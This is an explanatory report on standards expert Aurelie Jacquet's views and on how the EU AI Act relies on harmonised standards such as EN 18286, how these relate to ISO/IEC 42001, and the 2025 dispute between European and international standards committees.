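# Aurelie Jacquet on the EU AI Act, Harmonised Standards and International Interoperability

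## Who Aurelie Jacquet is and what she argues

Aurelie Jacquet is a former litigator who advises companies and governments on how to manage artificial intelligence. According to Technology and Security's *Scaling AI Responsibly*, the web page for a 2026 podcast interview with her, she runs the firm Ethical AI Consulting and chairs Australia's national committee on AI standards. As chair, she leads the Australian delegation to the international body that writes AI standards. She is also an AI expert for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

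Jacquet argues that countries will keep passing different AI laws but can still agree on the practical steps a careful organisation takes, and that international standards should set out those steps. She wants Australia to help write these standards. The European Union's AI Act is a hard test of her argument because the EU relies on standards for much of the law's technical detail and has its own committee to write them.

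### Standards, laws and certificates

Suppose a small company wants to sell payroll software to a hospital, and the hospital's purchasing department asks whether the company follows ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract says otherwise, though the hospital is free to buy from someone else. Privacy law, by contrast, binds the company whether or not any customer asks about it. If the hospital would rather not take the company's word, the company can pay an independent body to check its practices against the standard and issue a certificate. This process, called certification, gives the buyer evidence that the company follows the standard, but it does not release the company from the law.

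Jacquet uses ISO/IEC 27001 to explain her own work. In her interview with Technology and Security, she said that buyers routinely ask suppliers about that standard, and that she would love people to realise that an equivalent now exists for AI. She meant ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and controls an organisation uses to manage its AI.

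Volunteer experts write these documents in committees that work by consensus. Matilda Rhode of the British Standards Institution explained the process at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, in a session that Jacquet also joined (transcript in Digital Watch, *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards*, 2023). The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By October 2025 it had published 39 standards and had 45 more in development, according to Australia's national standards body, Standards Australia (2025).

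Countries take part in SC 42 through national mirror committees, groups of experts that form each country's position on the international committee's work. Jacquet chairs Australia's mirror committee. When SC 42 circulates a draft on testing for bias, for example, the Australian experts agree on their comments, and the delegation argues for them at the international meeting.

At the European level, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. JTC 21 writes the standards that support the AI Act. It also adopts suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Luxembourg's national committee gives its members access to both JTC 21 and SC 42, as ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) explains.

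Anyone with a stake can in principle join this work, but large companies are much better represented than small ones, and industry better than civil society, as Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told the 2023 session. Holly Hamblett of Consumers International said there that consumer interests tend to be considered at the end, as an afterthought. Another member of the audience objected that governments almost never adopt the standards that internet engineers write in their own organisations. Jacquet acknowledged part of the problem, saying that Australia's delegates are volunteers, some of whom need government help to travel, and that smaller businesses use the finished standards less than large ones do.

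A voluntary standard can come to function as a law if Parliament makes it compulsory. Jacquet told the same session that every New South Wales public service using AI must go through the state's AI assurance framework, which draws on standards. ARM Hub's *Prime Minister Albanese* reports that Australia's Prime Minister has since announced a set of mandatory AI standards, due to go to Parliament early next year.

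ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the way an organisation manages its AI, although Jacquet often speaks of certifying "AI systems" and described the standard in those terms in 2023. A company could be certified under it and still sell a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly. Ashley Casovan, then head of the Responsible AI Institute, made this distinction at the 2023 session, saying that ISO/IEC 42001 is for evaluating a management system and that checking a product requires something more.

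### What she took from trading and privacy

Jacquet's argument grew out of her earlier jobs. She worked as a litigator and in international arbitration, where parties can choose the forum and governing law for their dispute. She then handled compliance in capital markets for algorithmic traders, whose software buys and sells without a person approving each order. Later she worked on privacy at a large organisation.

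Jacquet's most repeated advice, to "monitor, monitor, monitor", comes from her trading job. A trading algorithm's behaviour shifts with the market, and a firm that has not been watching can only work out afterwards what happened. Similarly, early machine-learning systems performed worse over time, and firms had to know when and why before they could retrain them. Developers also keep retraining generative models, so a company that uses one has to check after each change that it still performs as it should. Because automation also repeats mistakes at scale, Jacquet wants every deployment to have a fail-safe, meaning a way to replace the algorithm with something safer.

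She acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with markets. Trading is fully digital and traceable, so a regulator can see which algorithm pushed a price and ask the firm to justify the trade. AI mostly lacks the infrastructure for this. When AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) bid up the price of a pair of tennis shoes, nobody outside can see it happen. She thinks this is why governments are asking for registers of AI systems, and she expects some way of recording interactions between agents to follow.

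She also objects to treating each new kind of AI as a new problem. She says she was already looking at incidents involving bias, unreliability and intellectual property in 2018, and that the move from older machine learning to generative AI and then to agents has needed only small adaptations. So she tells organisations to extend the controls they have. Security teams that once protected only data now have to protect the model as well, and a company can apply ISO/IEC 42001 on top of the security standard it already follows.

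That is sensible advice for a bank, which has managed the risks of mathematical models for years. It is harder to apply elsewhere, and Jacquet concedes that for most organisations monitoring a product after release is "brand new". Her confidence that existing practices will carry over may also not extend to the most capable models. She does not believe in artificial general intelligence, but she sees a conflict between the researchers who study the safety of these models and the people who manage risk inside companies, and she thinks the two groups will have to come closer together.

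Jacquet learned from working on privacy to expect several legal regimes to apply at once. She has had to work out how different countries' privacy laws interact, and says the overlap makes technology very hard to use. With AI, a company faces cybersecurity law, data law and AI law together. This is one reason she likes only some aspects of the EU AI Act. Her privacy work also made her wary of rules that look good on paper but are hard to apply. She recalls guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that offered four or five ways of explaining data use to different kinds of people, and says organisations found it very hard to put into practice. She also thinks long privacy notices help neither the customer nor the company.

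Jacquet also told the podcast that she once belonged to a group of experts who briefed the European Commission on how AI policy was developing around the world, under a project she called "EU AI Outreach". GFA Consulting Group's *International alliance for a human-centric approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes an EU-funded contract that fits her account. It was worth about €2.5 million and ran from 2020 to 2024, with Japan, Canada and Australia as its first dialogue partners. The EU wanted its "human-centred" approach to become a global reference, which is a more ambitious goal than Jacquet's, since she expects national approaches to stay different.

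### The argument in four steps

Put together, her statements amount to this:

1. Laws will differ. Jacquet says she has never seen the world adopt one regulation, and her years in arbitration gave her no reason to expect it.
2. Detailed practice can still be shared. Two countries with different AI laws can agree on the key controls an organisation should have, as she says Australia and Singapore did when both adopted ISO/IEC 42001.
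3. International standards record that practice. Experts from government, universities and industry work out what good practice is, and each country can then use the result under its own law.
4. Australia should help write them. Its rules and compliance practices are already tied up with those of other countries, so "we cannot be a taker, we need to shape".

Each step of this argument is hers, but the order is a reconstruction. She made much the same case in 2023, when she told the Internet Governance Forum that it is "good to see different practices" and that standards connect them. "It's not about unification, it's about harmonization", she said. She uses "harmonization" loosely to mean making different approaches fit together. In EU law, "harmonised standard" has a much narrower meaning. It is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

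The argument depends most on its third step, which could fail in two ways. First, standards could split along the same lines as laws. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that favours international standards, sees that danger. *AI governance and standards* (ICC, 2025) describes countries and regions developing their own AI laws, policies "and even standards". Second, a shared standard may not count for much in law. Australia and Singapore can both adopt ISO/IEC 42001 without either country's regulators accepting a certificate as proof that a company has obeyed the rules. Agreement on good practice saves a company some work, but each government decides separately whether to give the standard legal recognition.

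Jacquet joined the standards work after seeing the wave of new regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. She concluded that industry needed to have best practices ready so that the rules would be, in her words, "industry informed". Her reasoning is understandable, since rules drafted without practical knowledge often work badly, but it means that giving industry a voice in regulation was part of her purpose from the start.

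### Where her views are on record, and what interests she has

The podcast interview, Hammond-Errey's *Scaling AI Responsibly* (2026), is the fullest source. The podcast directory gives its date as 24 March 2026, which fits Jacquet's mention of a standards summit in Korea the previous December. The conversation is long and informal, and the transcript has errors (ISO/IEC 42001 appears as "ISO 402001"), so her exact wording should be treated with some caution.

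Her other statements are shorter. In October 2025, when Sydney hosted an SC 42 meeting, Standards Australia quoted her as saying that the country's experts had worked with 49 others since 2017 on practices covering data quality, bias, risk management, testing and certification. The 2023 session is useful mainly as history. Its transcript is also rough, but the official record, IGF's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), confirms the outline of what she said about Australia's programmes.

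She also contributed to a longer work on trade. Standards Australia's *Standards and Artificial Intelligence in the APEC Region* (2023) announced a joint publication with her on how international standards could help Asia-Pacific businesses expand their use of AI. APEC (2024), the region's economic forum, later published a 62-page report on the subject, which argues that the forum's members must use such standards to reduce risk, support innovation and keep markets open. Because the report is a joint product, it is weaker evidence of her personal views than the interview. A panel on regional standards that she joined in Singapore on 21 April 2026 is also weaker evidence, because AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) summarises the discussion without attributing any point to her.

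Jacquet does not discuss JTC 21 by name in any of these sources. The closest she comes is a remark in 2023 that CEN-CENELEC and the European Commission had taken an interest in the international work from the beginning, and that the Commission had attended ISO meetings since 2018. Her views on European standards in these sources therefore concern the general approach rather than what JTC 21 has produced.

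Jacquet earns her living by advising large companies. She told the podcast that she had recently worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on its guidance for building AI responsibly, and had helped with a report in which the Commonwealth Bank of Australia describes its use of AI. AWS and Microsoft were among the sponsors of the Sydney meeting. She also works in certification, and co-chaired an AI certification programme developed for the World Economic Forum, according to *Think tank to help Australian business scale AI*, a profile by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. If more buyers ask for ISO/IEC 42001, demand will grow for the kind of advice and certification she provides. Her work has also taught her what happens when a company tries to put a standard into practice, so her evidence is probably strongest on that question and weaker on whether standards protect people outside the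 company.

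## How the AI Act relies on harmonised standards

In her interview with Technology and Security, Jacquet gave Europe credit for building the EU AI Act on principles and then adding standards to guide the people who apply it, though she said the arrangement is not perfect. She thinks prescriptive laws become outdated. Some rules, for instance, define the most capable AI models by a number that soon becomes obsolete as the technology advances. Principles alone don't work well either, because companies trying to follow principle-based privacy law "didn't know where to go". Standards can supply the missing detail, and she likes that they allow for change, since rewriting a law is "really challenging".

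Jacquet also worries about overlapping laws. The Act is a horizontal law, meaning it applies to AI in every sector, and she finds such laws "very difficult to implement" alongside existing ones, such as those on security. AI concerns every regulator at once, and each has to learn what is different about it. She remembers the same problem from algorithmic trading.

She said this in early 2026. A few months later the EU amended the Act and published the first standard written for it, so there is now some evidence on both points.

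### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act classes hiring tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, as high-risk. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) to have a quality management system, including written procedures for designing and testing the product, handling data and dealing with problems after the sale. But the Act does not specify how often to run a test or how detailed the records must be.

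Since 1985, the EU has used legislation to set "essential requirements" and European standards to fill in the technical detail. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process starts with a formal request from the Commission. On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act's final text settled what the standards needed to cover. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, the quality management standard, lists the two requests as M/593 and M/613. Other subjects in the programme include risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

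Experts appointed by national standards bodies then draft the text in JTC 21. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

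When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to public enquiry, and anyone interested can comment through a national standards body. Under the normal procedure, the members then hold a formal vote, and ratification follows. The draft of EN 18286 entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, the first AI Act standard to reach that stage, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

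Even then, the standard had no special legal effect. The Commission must first decide whether a finished standard does what the request asked and protects people as well as the Act requires. Its checklist calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that other people can reproduce, and requirements about the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is awkward to apply to a standard about how a company organises itself.

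If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption covers only those requirements, so a hiring-software company with excellent quality management must still show that its data are suitable and that a person can properly oversee the tool.

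EN 18286 reached this stage in October 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on the 14th, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which leaves out Article 17 on quality management. Yet it also requested a quality management standard, and in a later reply to the Ombudsman it treated Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard could provide the presumption. A company relying on EN 18286 should therefore check what the decision citing the standard covers.

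### Why few companies may choose another route

The hiring-software company does not have to use EN 18286. It can design its own quality management system and explain how each part satisfies Article 17. This could suit a large company with established procedures and good lawyers. For most others it means extra work and a less certain result, because an authority may read the law differently. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't present that instead, since the Commission has found that standard unsuitable for meeting Article 17.

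CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promises companies legal certainty and a clearer way to demonstrate conformity. Some EU product laws also let manufacturers choose an assessment procedure based on harmonised standards, which can spare them an assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when their product contains high-risk AI.

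The Act also allows the European Commission to write its own technical rules, known as common specifications. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it was considering guidance to cover the gaps. The 2026 amendment eases Article 17 by letting all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified form of quality management that the Act had reserved for the smallest companies.

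EN 18286 is therefore voluntary in law, but it will probably become the normal way to comply. That makes it important for the remaining standards to arrive on time and for the right people to have a say in them.

### Have standards made the law easier to change?

So far, the record does not support Jacquet's claim about speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the EU published it in July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard, on quality management, took about as long, from its request in May 2023 to its citation in October 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair to the committee, which began work while politicians were still negotiating the Act.

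The delay also forced a change in the law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 8 July the European Parliament and Council postponed them, with the following results:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

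The legislators attributed the postponement to late standards, other late guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. They concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly. JTC 21 was therefore only partly responsible, and the legislators might have postponed the deadline even if the standards had been ready on time.

Postponing the deadline also has a lasting effect, because more systems can reach the market before the new requirements apply. A company that puts a system on the market before then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those requirements, as long as it leaves the design unchanged. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027, for example, could stay outside the main rules for years.

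The Commission proposed the amendment to the AI Act in November 2025, and it was in force by 27 July 2026. That is less time than EN 18286 took to get from public enquiry to citation. Governments can evidently amend a law quickly when they are worried enough about a deadline, but few companies would want to depend on that happening often.

Jacquet could reasonably answer that she was talking about updating standards, which nobody has yet had to do under the AI Act. A second edition of EN 18286 should be easier to write than the first. But the experts would still have to agree on the new text, which would then need the Commission's assessment and a new citation before it could provide a presumption of conformity. There is no evidence yet that updates will be quick, though they may be quicker than legislating.

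Financial services, another example she gave in the same interview, may be a better model for speed. Regulators issued directions and updated them as the technology matured, which a regulator can do without waiting for a committee to reach consensus. But guidance from the Commission would not give companies the legal protection they get from a cited standard.

Most of the programme is still unfinished. CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up the drafting. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any AI Act standards. When CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286, it called the document the first AI Act standard and said others would follow on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other areas. The hiring-software company has a little under 14 months from the citation of EN 18286 to meet its December 2027 deadline. It will have less time to apply each of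 the later standards, which deal more directly with whether the tool works and treats people fairly.

### The problem of overlapping laws

Jacquet's criticism of the Act as a horizontal law looks stronger now that the EU has changed several of the rules she was worried about. The European Parliament and Council accepted that some product laws may already protect people as well as the AI Act does. They told the Commission to identify those cases by 2 August 2027 and specify which of the Act's duties it can limit. They also made the Commission responsible for guidelines on fitting AI risks into companies' existing risk and quality systems, which is close to what Jacquet recommends to her clients.

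The legislators went further with machinery, moving it out of most of the AI Act. They told the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, machine makers can use the ones written for the AI Act.

EU law already partly addressed Jacquet's own example, security. A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the matching cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. Some of the friction she described may have come from companies not knowing how the laws fit together, but needing a specialist to find this out is still a problem for a company.

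The EU has kept its horizontal law, and there is a good argument for doing so. Legislators think the AI Act deals with risks, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, that product laws do not specifically address. Medical devices already have detailed safety rules, but hiring software has no product-safety law of its own. If Europe regulated AI only through existing product laws, it would need another way to make sellers test hiring tools before employers use them on applicants.

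The amendment also aims to reduce the overlap through standards. It calls on the Commission to request new ones that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws, so that manufacturers need not repeat tests and paperwork. This is sensible, but it gives the standards organisations more to write before they have finished the original programme.

### Who gets to write the rules

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how Europe produces these standards. It said that private organisations were writing rules with legal effect behind closed doors, and that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants taking part, and the minutes and working documents of the meetings.

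The complaint matters more for AI than for the dimensions of a plug. Experts writing a standard on data for hiring tools may have to decide how a provider should look for discrimination and what it should do if it finds any. Engineers can explain the options, but the choice also affects people's rights.

EU case law gives the group some support. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. CEN and CENELEC hold copyright in their standards, which national bodies sell, so people could have to pay to read rules with legal effect. In March 2024 the court overturned the Commission's refusal to let two non-profit organisations see such standards, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024).

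The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. By that reasoning, anyone can now request access to EN 18286. The Commission does not accept the same duty for drafts and minutes, arguing that they have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders therefore gain a right to the text only after the experts have finished it. They can comment during public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

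On secrecy, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the code of conduct that CEN and CENELEC present at the start of every meeting, which lists transparency as a principle. This is not very reassuring, because under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, without consent.

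The Commission makes a better case for involving industry. Turning a legal duty into a workable test takes technical knowledge, and the companies that build AI have much of it. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the providers who have to use the standards. These are reasons to let companies take part, but they do not explain why the public shouldn't know which ones do.

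Outsiders also can't easily check whether industry dominates JTC 21. The Commission cites a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. The "independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant wants them to declare those clients.

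The evidence that other interests have some influence is firmer. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this. ANEC's grants average about €1.37 million a year and cover its work on all kinds of standards. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process. CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to keep people informed about the AI work, with a dedicated website and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers.

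The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took the objection seriously. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not yet decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

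Her decision clears the Commission's conduct but leaves the question of representation open, and Jacquet's approach does not fully answer it. She told Technology and Security that expert advice works best when government, academia and industry all take part, which she called a "triumvirate". That list leaves out consumer groups and trade unions. The European system does pay some of them to attend, although it keeps the minutes of the meetings private.

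## How European and international standards work together, and where they diverge

Jacquet's argument assumes that countries with different laws can still share a standard. Europe is a good test of this because JTC 21 can adopt a standard from SC 42, develop one jointly with it, or write its own. It has done all three, but joint development had problems in October 2025.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

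An SC 42 standard begins as a proposal from a member country or from the committee itself. If enough members support it, a working group of experts writes a draft and national bodies comment on it. After the group addresses the comments, the countries vote on a revised draft. Each participating country has one vote, so Australia's counts for as much as Germany's. A second vote on the final text may follow before publication.

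SC 42's standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, illustrates the pace of international standards work. The standard gives guidance on how people can monitor and control an AI system. Countries had 12 weeks to vote on the draft, from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In July 2026, ILNAS still listed the standard as under development.

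By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to ILNAS, up from 39 and 45 the previous October.

Jacquet told Standards Australia that its committee had been "shaping and influencing" the international standards since the beginning, in 2017. Standards Australia expected more than 180 experts at the Sydney meeting, the first hosted in Australia. This is good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of influence, because neither Jacquet nor Standards Australia pointed to a requirement that Australian experts had written or changed.

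### The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

CEN and ISO signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid doing the same work twice. Their highest goal is to publish identical standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), a set of training slides. CENELEC has a similar arrangement with the IEC, the Frankfurt Agreement. Both agreements are relevant to AI because SC 42 is a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, and JTC 21 is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC.

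The Vienna Agreement gives priority to international work. When ISO and CEN develop a standard together, ISO leads by default. CEN can lead only if a simple majority of ISO's participating members from outside CEN agree. The leading organisation drafts the text, while the other receives early versions, comments on them and can send representatives to meetings. Both then put the same draft to a vote at the same time. CEN also promises to respond adequately to comments from ISO members that don't belong to CEN. CEN's membership covers 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the UK and Norway.

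A joint standard can support an EU law too. During the voting, the draft includes an annex that links its clauses to the law, but the annex is published only in the European edition. Jacquet hopes for something very close to this arrangement, in which companies in Sydney and Berlin could follow the same requirements and only the Berlin company would need the legal references.

However, European law can delay the international text. Consultants from Ernst & Young assess draft harmonised standards for the European Commission. If they find just before the final vote that a joint ISO and CEN draft falls short, the two organisations suspend the vote for up to 12 weeks and have seven weeks to agree on what to do. They can revise the draft, remove its links to EU law, abandon it or continue separately. Countries with no stake in the EU law may have to wait, or accept changes made to satisfy it.

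Perhaps for this reason, harmonised standards are less international than European standards in general. CEN shares about 35% of its whole portfolio with ISO. Of the harmonised standards it had offered for citation by the end of March 2026, 28.5% were identical to ISO standards or based on them, and the rest had no relation to ISO. It was therefore normal for Europe to write its own standard for the AI Act.

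### Adopting, sharing and going alone

Adoption is the simplest way for Europe to use SC 42's work. Between 20 November 2025 and 12 February 2026, CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard. CEN's members must give an adopted document the status of a national standard, but adoption does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does, is an example of parallel development. SC 42 leads work on ISO/IEC 24970, which describes the logging capabilities a system should have and how to structure the records. European and international members considered the same draft in a consultation that closed on 10 February 2026. The two committees are also working together on a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities and on ways to evaluate language-processing systems.

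EN 18286, the quality management standard, and a planned standard on evaluating computer vision are both solely European projects, although the counterpart for language is a joint European and international one. The subject alone evidently doesn't determine whether the committees develop a standard jointly.

Europe can also build on an international standard. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) suggested this for transparency in its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. SC 42 was then preparing a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system. The JRC thought European experts could use the taxonomy as a foundation, if it covered enough, and add requirements on what providers must disclose. SC 42 has since published the taxonomy as ISO/IEC 12792.

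### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs from EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 have a lot in common. Under either one, a company assigns responsibilities, keeps records, manages risks and reviews how well its procedures work. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 even had an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The differences lie in what each standard is for:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
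|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help any organisation manage the AI it makes or uses | Help providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, comply with the AI Act |
| Whose risks come first | The organisation's, although it must also consider effects on people | Those of people whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system could harm |
| What an assessor examines | The organisation's AI management system | The provider's quality management throughout the life of its AI systems |
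| Legal effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |

If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, a company focused mainly on its own objectives may see a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity, and weigh it against the cost of fixing the tool. EN 18286 requires the company to treat the harm to applicants as a risk in its own right. The draft describes quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, and it includes advice on consulting affected people about their rights. The consumer organisation ANEC helped write the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

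The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 differ partly in emphasis, since ISO/IEC 42001 also asks organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals and society. But the standard leaves more to their judgement. *EU AI Act unpacked #10* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, gives logging as an example. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must log events at least while the system is in use, and can decide whether to do so at other stages. The AI Act requires logging throughout the system's lifetime, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. The logs must also help to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

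Some of the Act's duties have no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company would still have to sign an EU declaration of conformity and put the CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance, on its high-risk system. The Act also bans some practices, such as social scoring, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prohibit any use of AI. The law firm still considers the standard a useful starting point and thinks following it may be enough to meet some of the Act's requirements.

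### Why the Commission wanted more than the international standards

The JRC also criticised international AI standards beyond ISO/IEC 42001. It found that they tended to protect organisations' objectives, while the AI Act protects individuals. They also focused on how an organisation behaves, but the Act needs standards that address the risks of a particular product from its first design to its use by customers.

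An organisation could have excellent procedures for storing and checking its data and still train a hiring tool on a dataset with too few older workers. The JRC wanted standards to tie data measures to the risks a provider had identified, and to set out how to check whether a dataset is representative, correct and complete.

The JRC also needed firm requirements. A document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, because an authority would have nothing definite to check. SC 42's guidance on human oversight would therefore not be enough on its own. JTC 21 is writing a separate European standard on the subject.

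The JRC is part of the Commission, which decides whether standards are good enough for EU law, so it was not an outside judge. But its main point seems right. A standard that works for a bank in Singapore and a hospital in Canada has to leave room for different laws, and the AI Act needs a standard that leaves less room. Part of the JRC's criticism may be out of date. In 2024 it said that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as generative AI, but by late 2025 SC 42's members had approved amendments covering generative AI in two of its basic standards, subject to comments.

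The Commission's AI Office had similarly indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act, according to a newsletter post by adamleonsmith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

The Act does not oblige providers to follow any particular standard, but some people still think it makes ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory. Standards Australia made this mistake after a webinar led by a member of Australia's AI committee. In one answer in *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*, it warned companies that the Act "mandates adherence to standards like" ISO/IEC 42001 for high-risk uses. A company that believed this could pay for a certificate and wrongly think it had complied.

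The better argument for ISO/IEC 42001, from another answer at the same event, is that the standard is independent of any particular country's law, so organisations can use it around the world. For the same reason, it cannot cover everything the AI Act requires.

### The dispute of October 2025

By autumn 2025 JTC 21 was well behind schedule. The experts writing the risk management standard had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. The JRC had noticed in 2024 that the committee often struggled to agree on what new standards should cover.

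CEN and CENELEC responded in stages. On 30 September their technical board postponed new JTC 21 projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the November 2025 edition of ETUC's newsletter. On 14–16 October it adopted two more unusual measures:

- JTC 21 was to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

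The second measure would delay changes requested during the enquiry. If CEN and CENELEC skipped the vote, JTC 21 would deal with those comments in the next version, after the standard was already in use. For example, if a consumer group pointed out a weakness in a test for bias, companies could still rely on that test until the second edition.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. The organisations wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and said they had to balance speed against inclusiveness and consensus. They also pointed out that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. Some JTC 21 experts were still worried, and the committee's chair took their concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

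SC 42 met in Sydney the following week, from 20 to 24 October. On 27 October the news service MLex reported that SC 42 had decided not to develop two important AI Act standards in parallel with the Europeans. In *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*, Bertuzzi (2025) linked this decision to the suspension of the European consensus process. He also reported that the United States and other countries opposed CEN's leadership, and that the dispute threatened future cooperation.

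It is unclear which two standards were involved. If the objection was to CEN leading the drafting, the two were probably not the logging or language-processing standards, because ISO and IEC lead those. It is also unclear where SC 42 made the decision. ETUC's newsletter summary of the Sydney meeting does not mention it, but its writers had not attended and covered only what they considered relevant to civil society.

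The objection is understandable because, under joint development, countries outside Europe would have been voting on an international standard whose text a small group of European experts had finished. They might also have had to wait for a second edition to see their comments addressed, even though the Vienna Agreement commits CEN to respond to them properly. ISO would have been putting its name on a standard produced through a process with less room for disagreement than its own.

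The Europeans also had good reason to hurry. In October 2025, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were still due to apply in August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without standards. Countries outside the EU faced no such deadline. This difference in urgency may have mattered as much as any disagreement about the standards' content.

### What has happened since

CEN and CENELEC did not use their shortcut for EN 18286, so the members kept their final say on this standard, at least. The working group had agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October, the day the board's meeting began. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the catalogue of iTeh, a website that sells standards, shows that a formal vote closed on 11 June.

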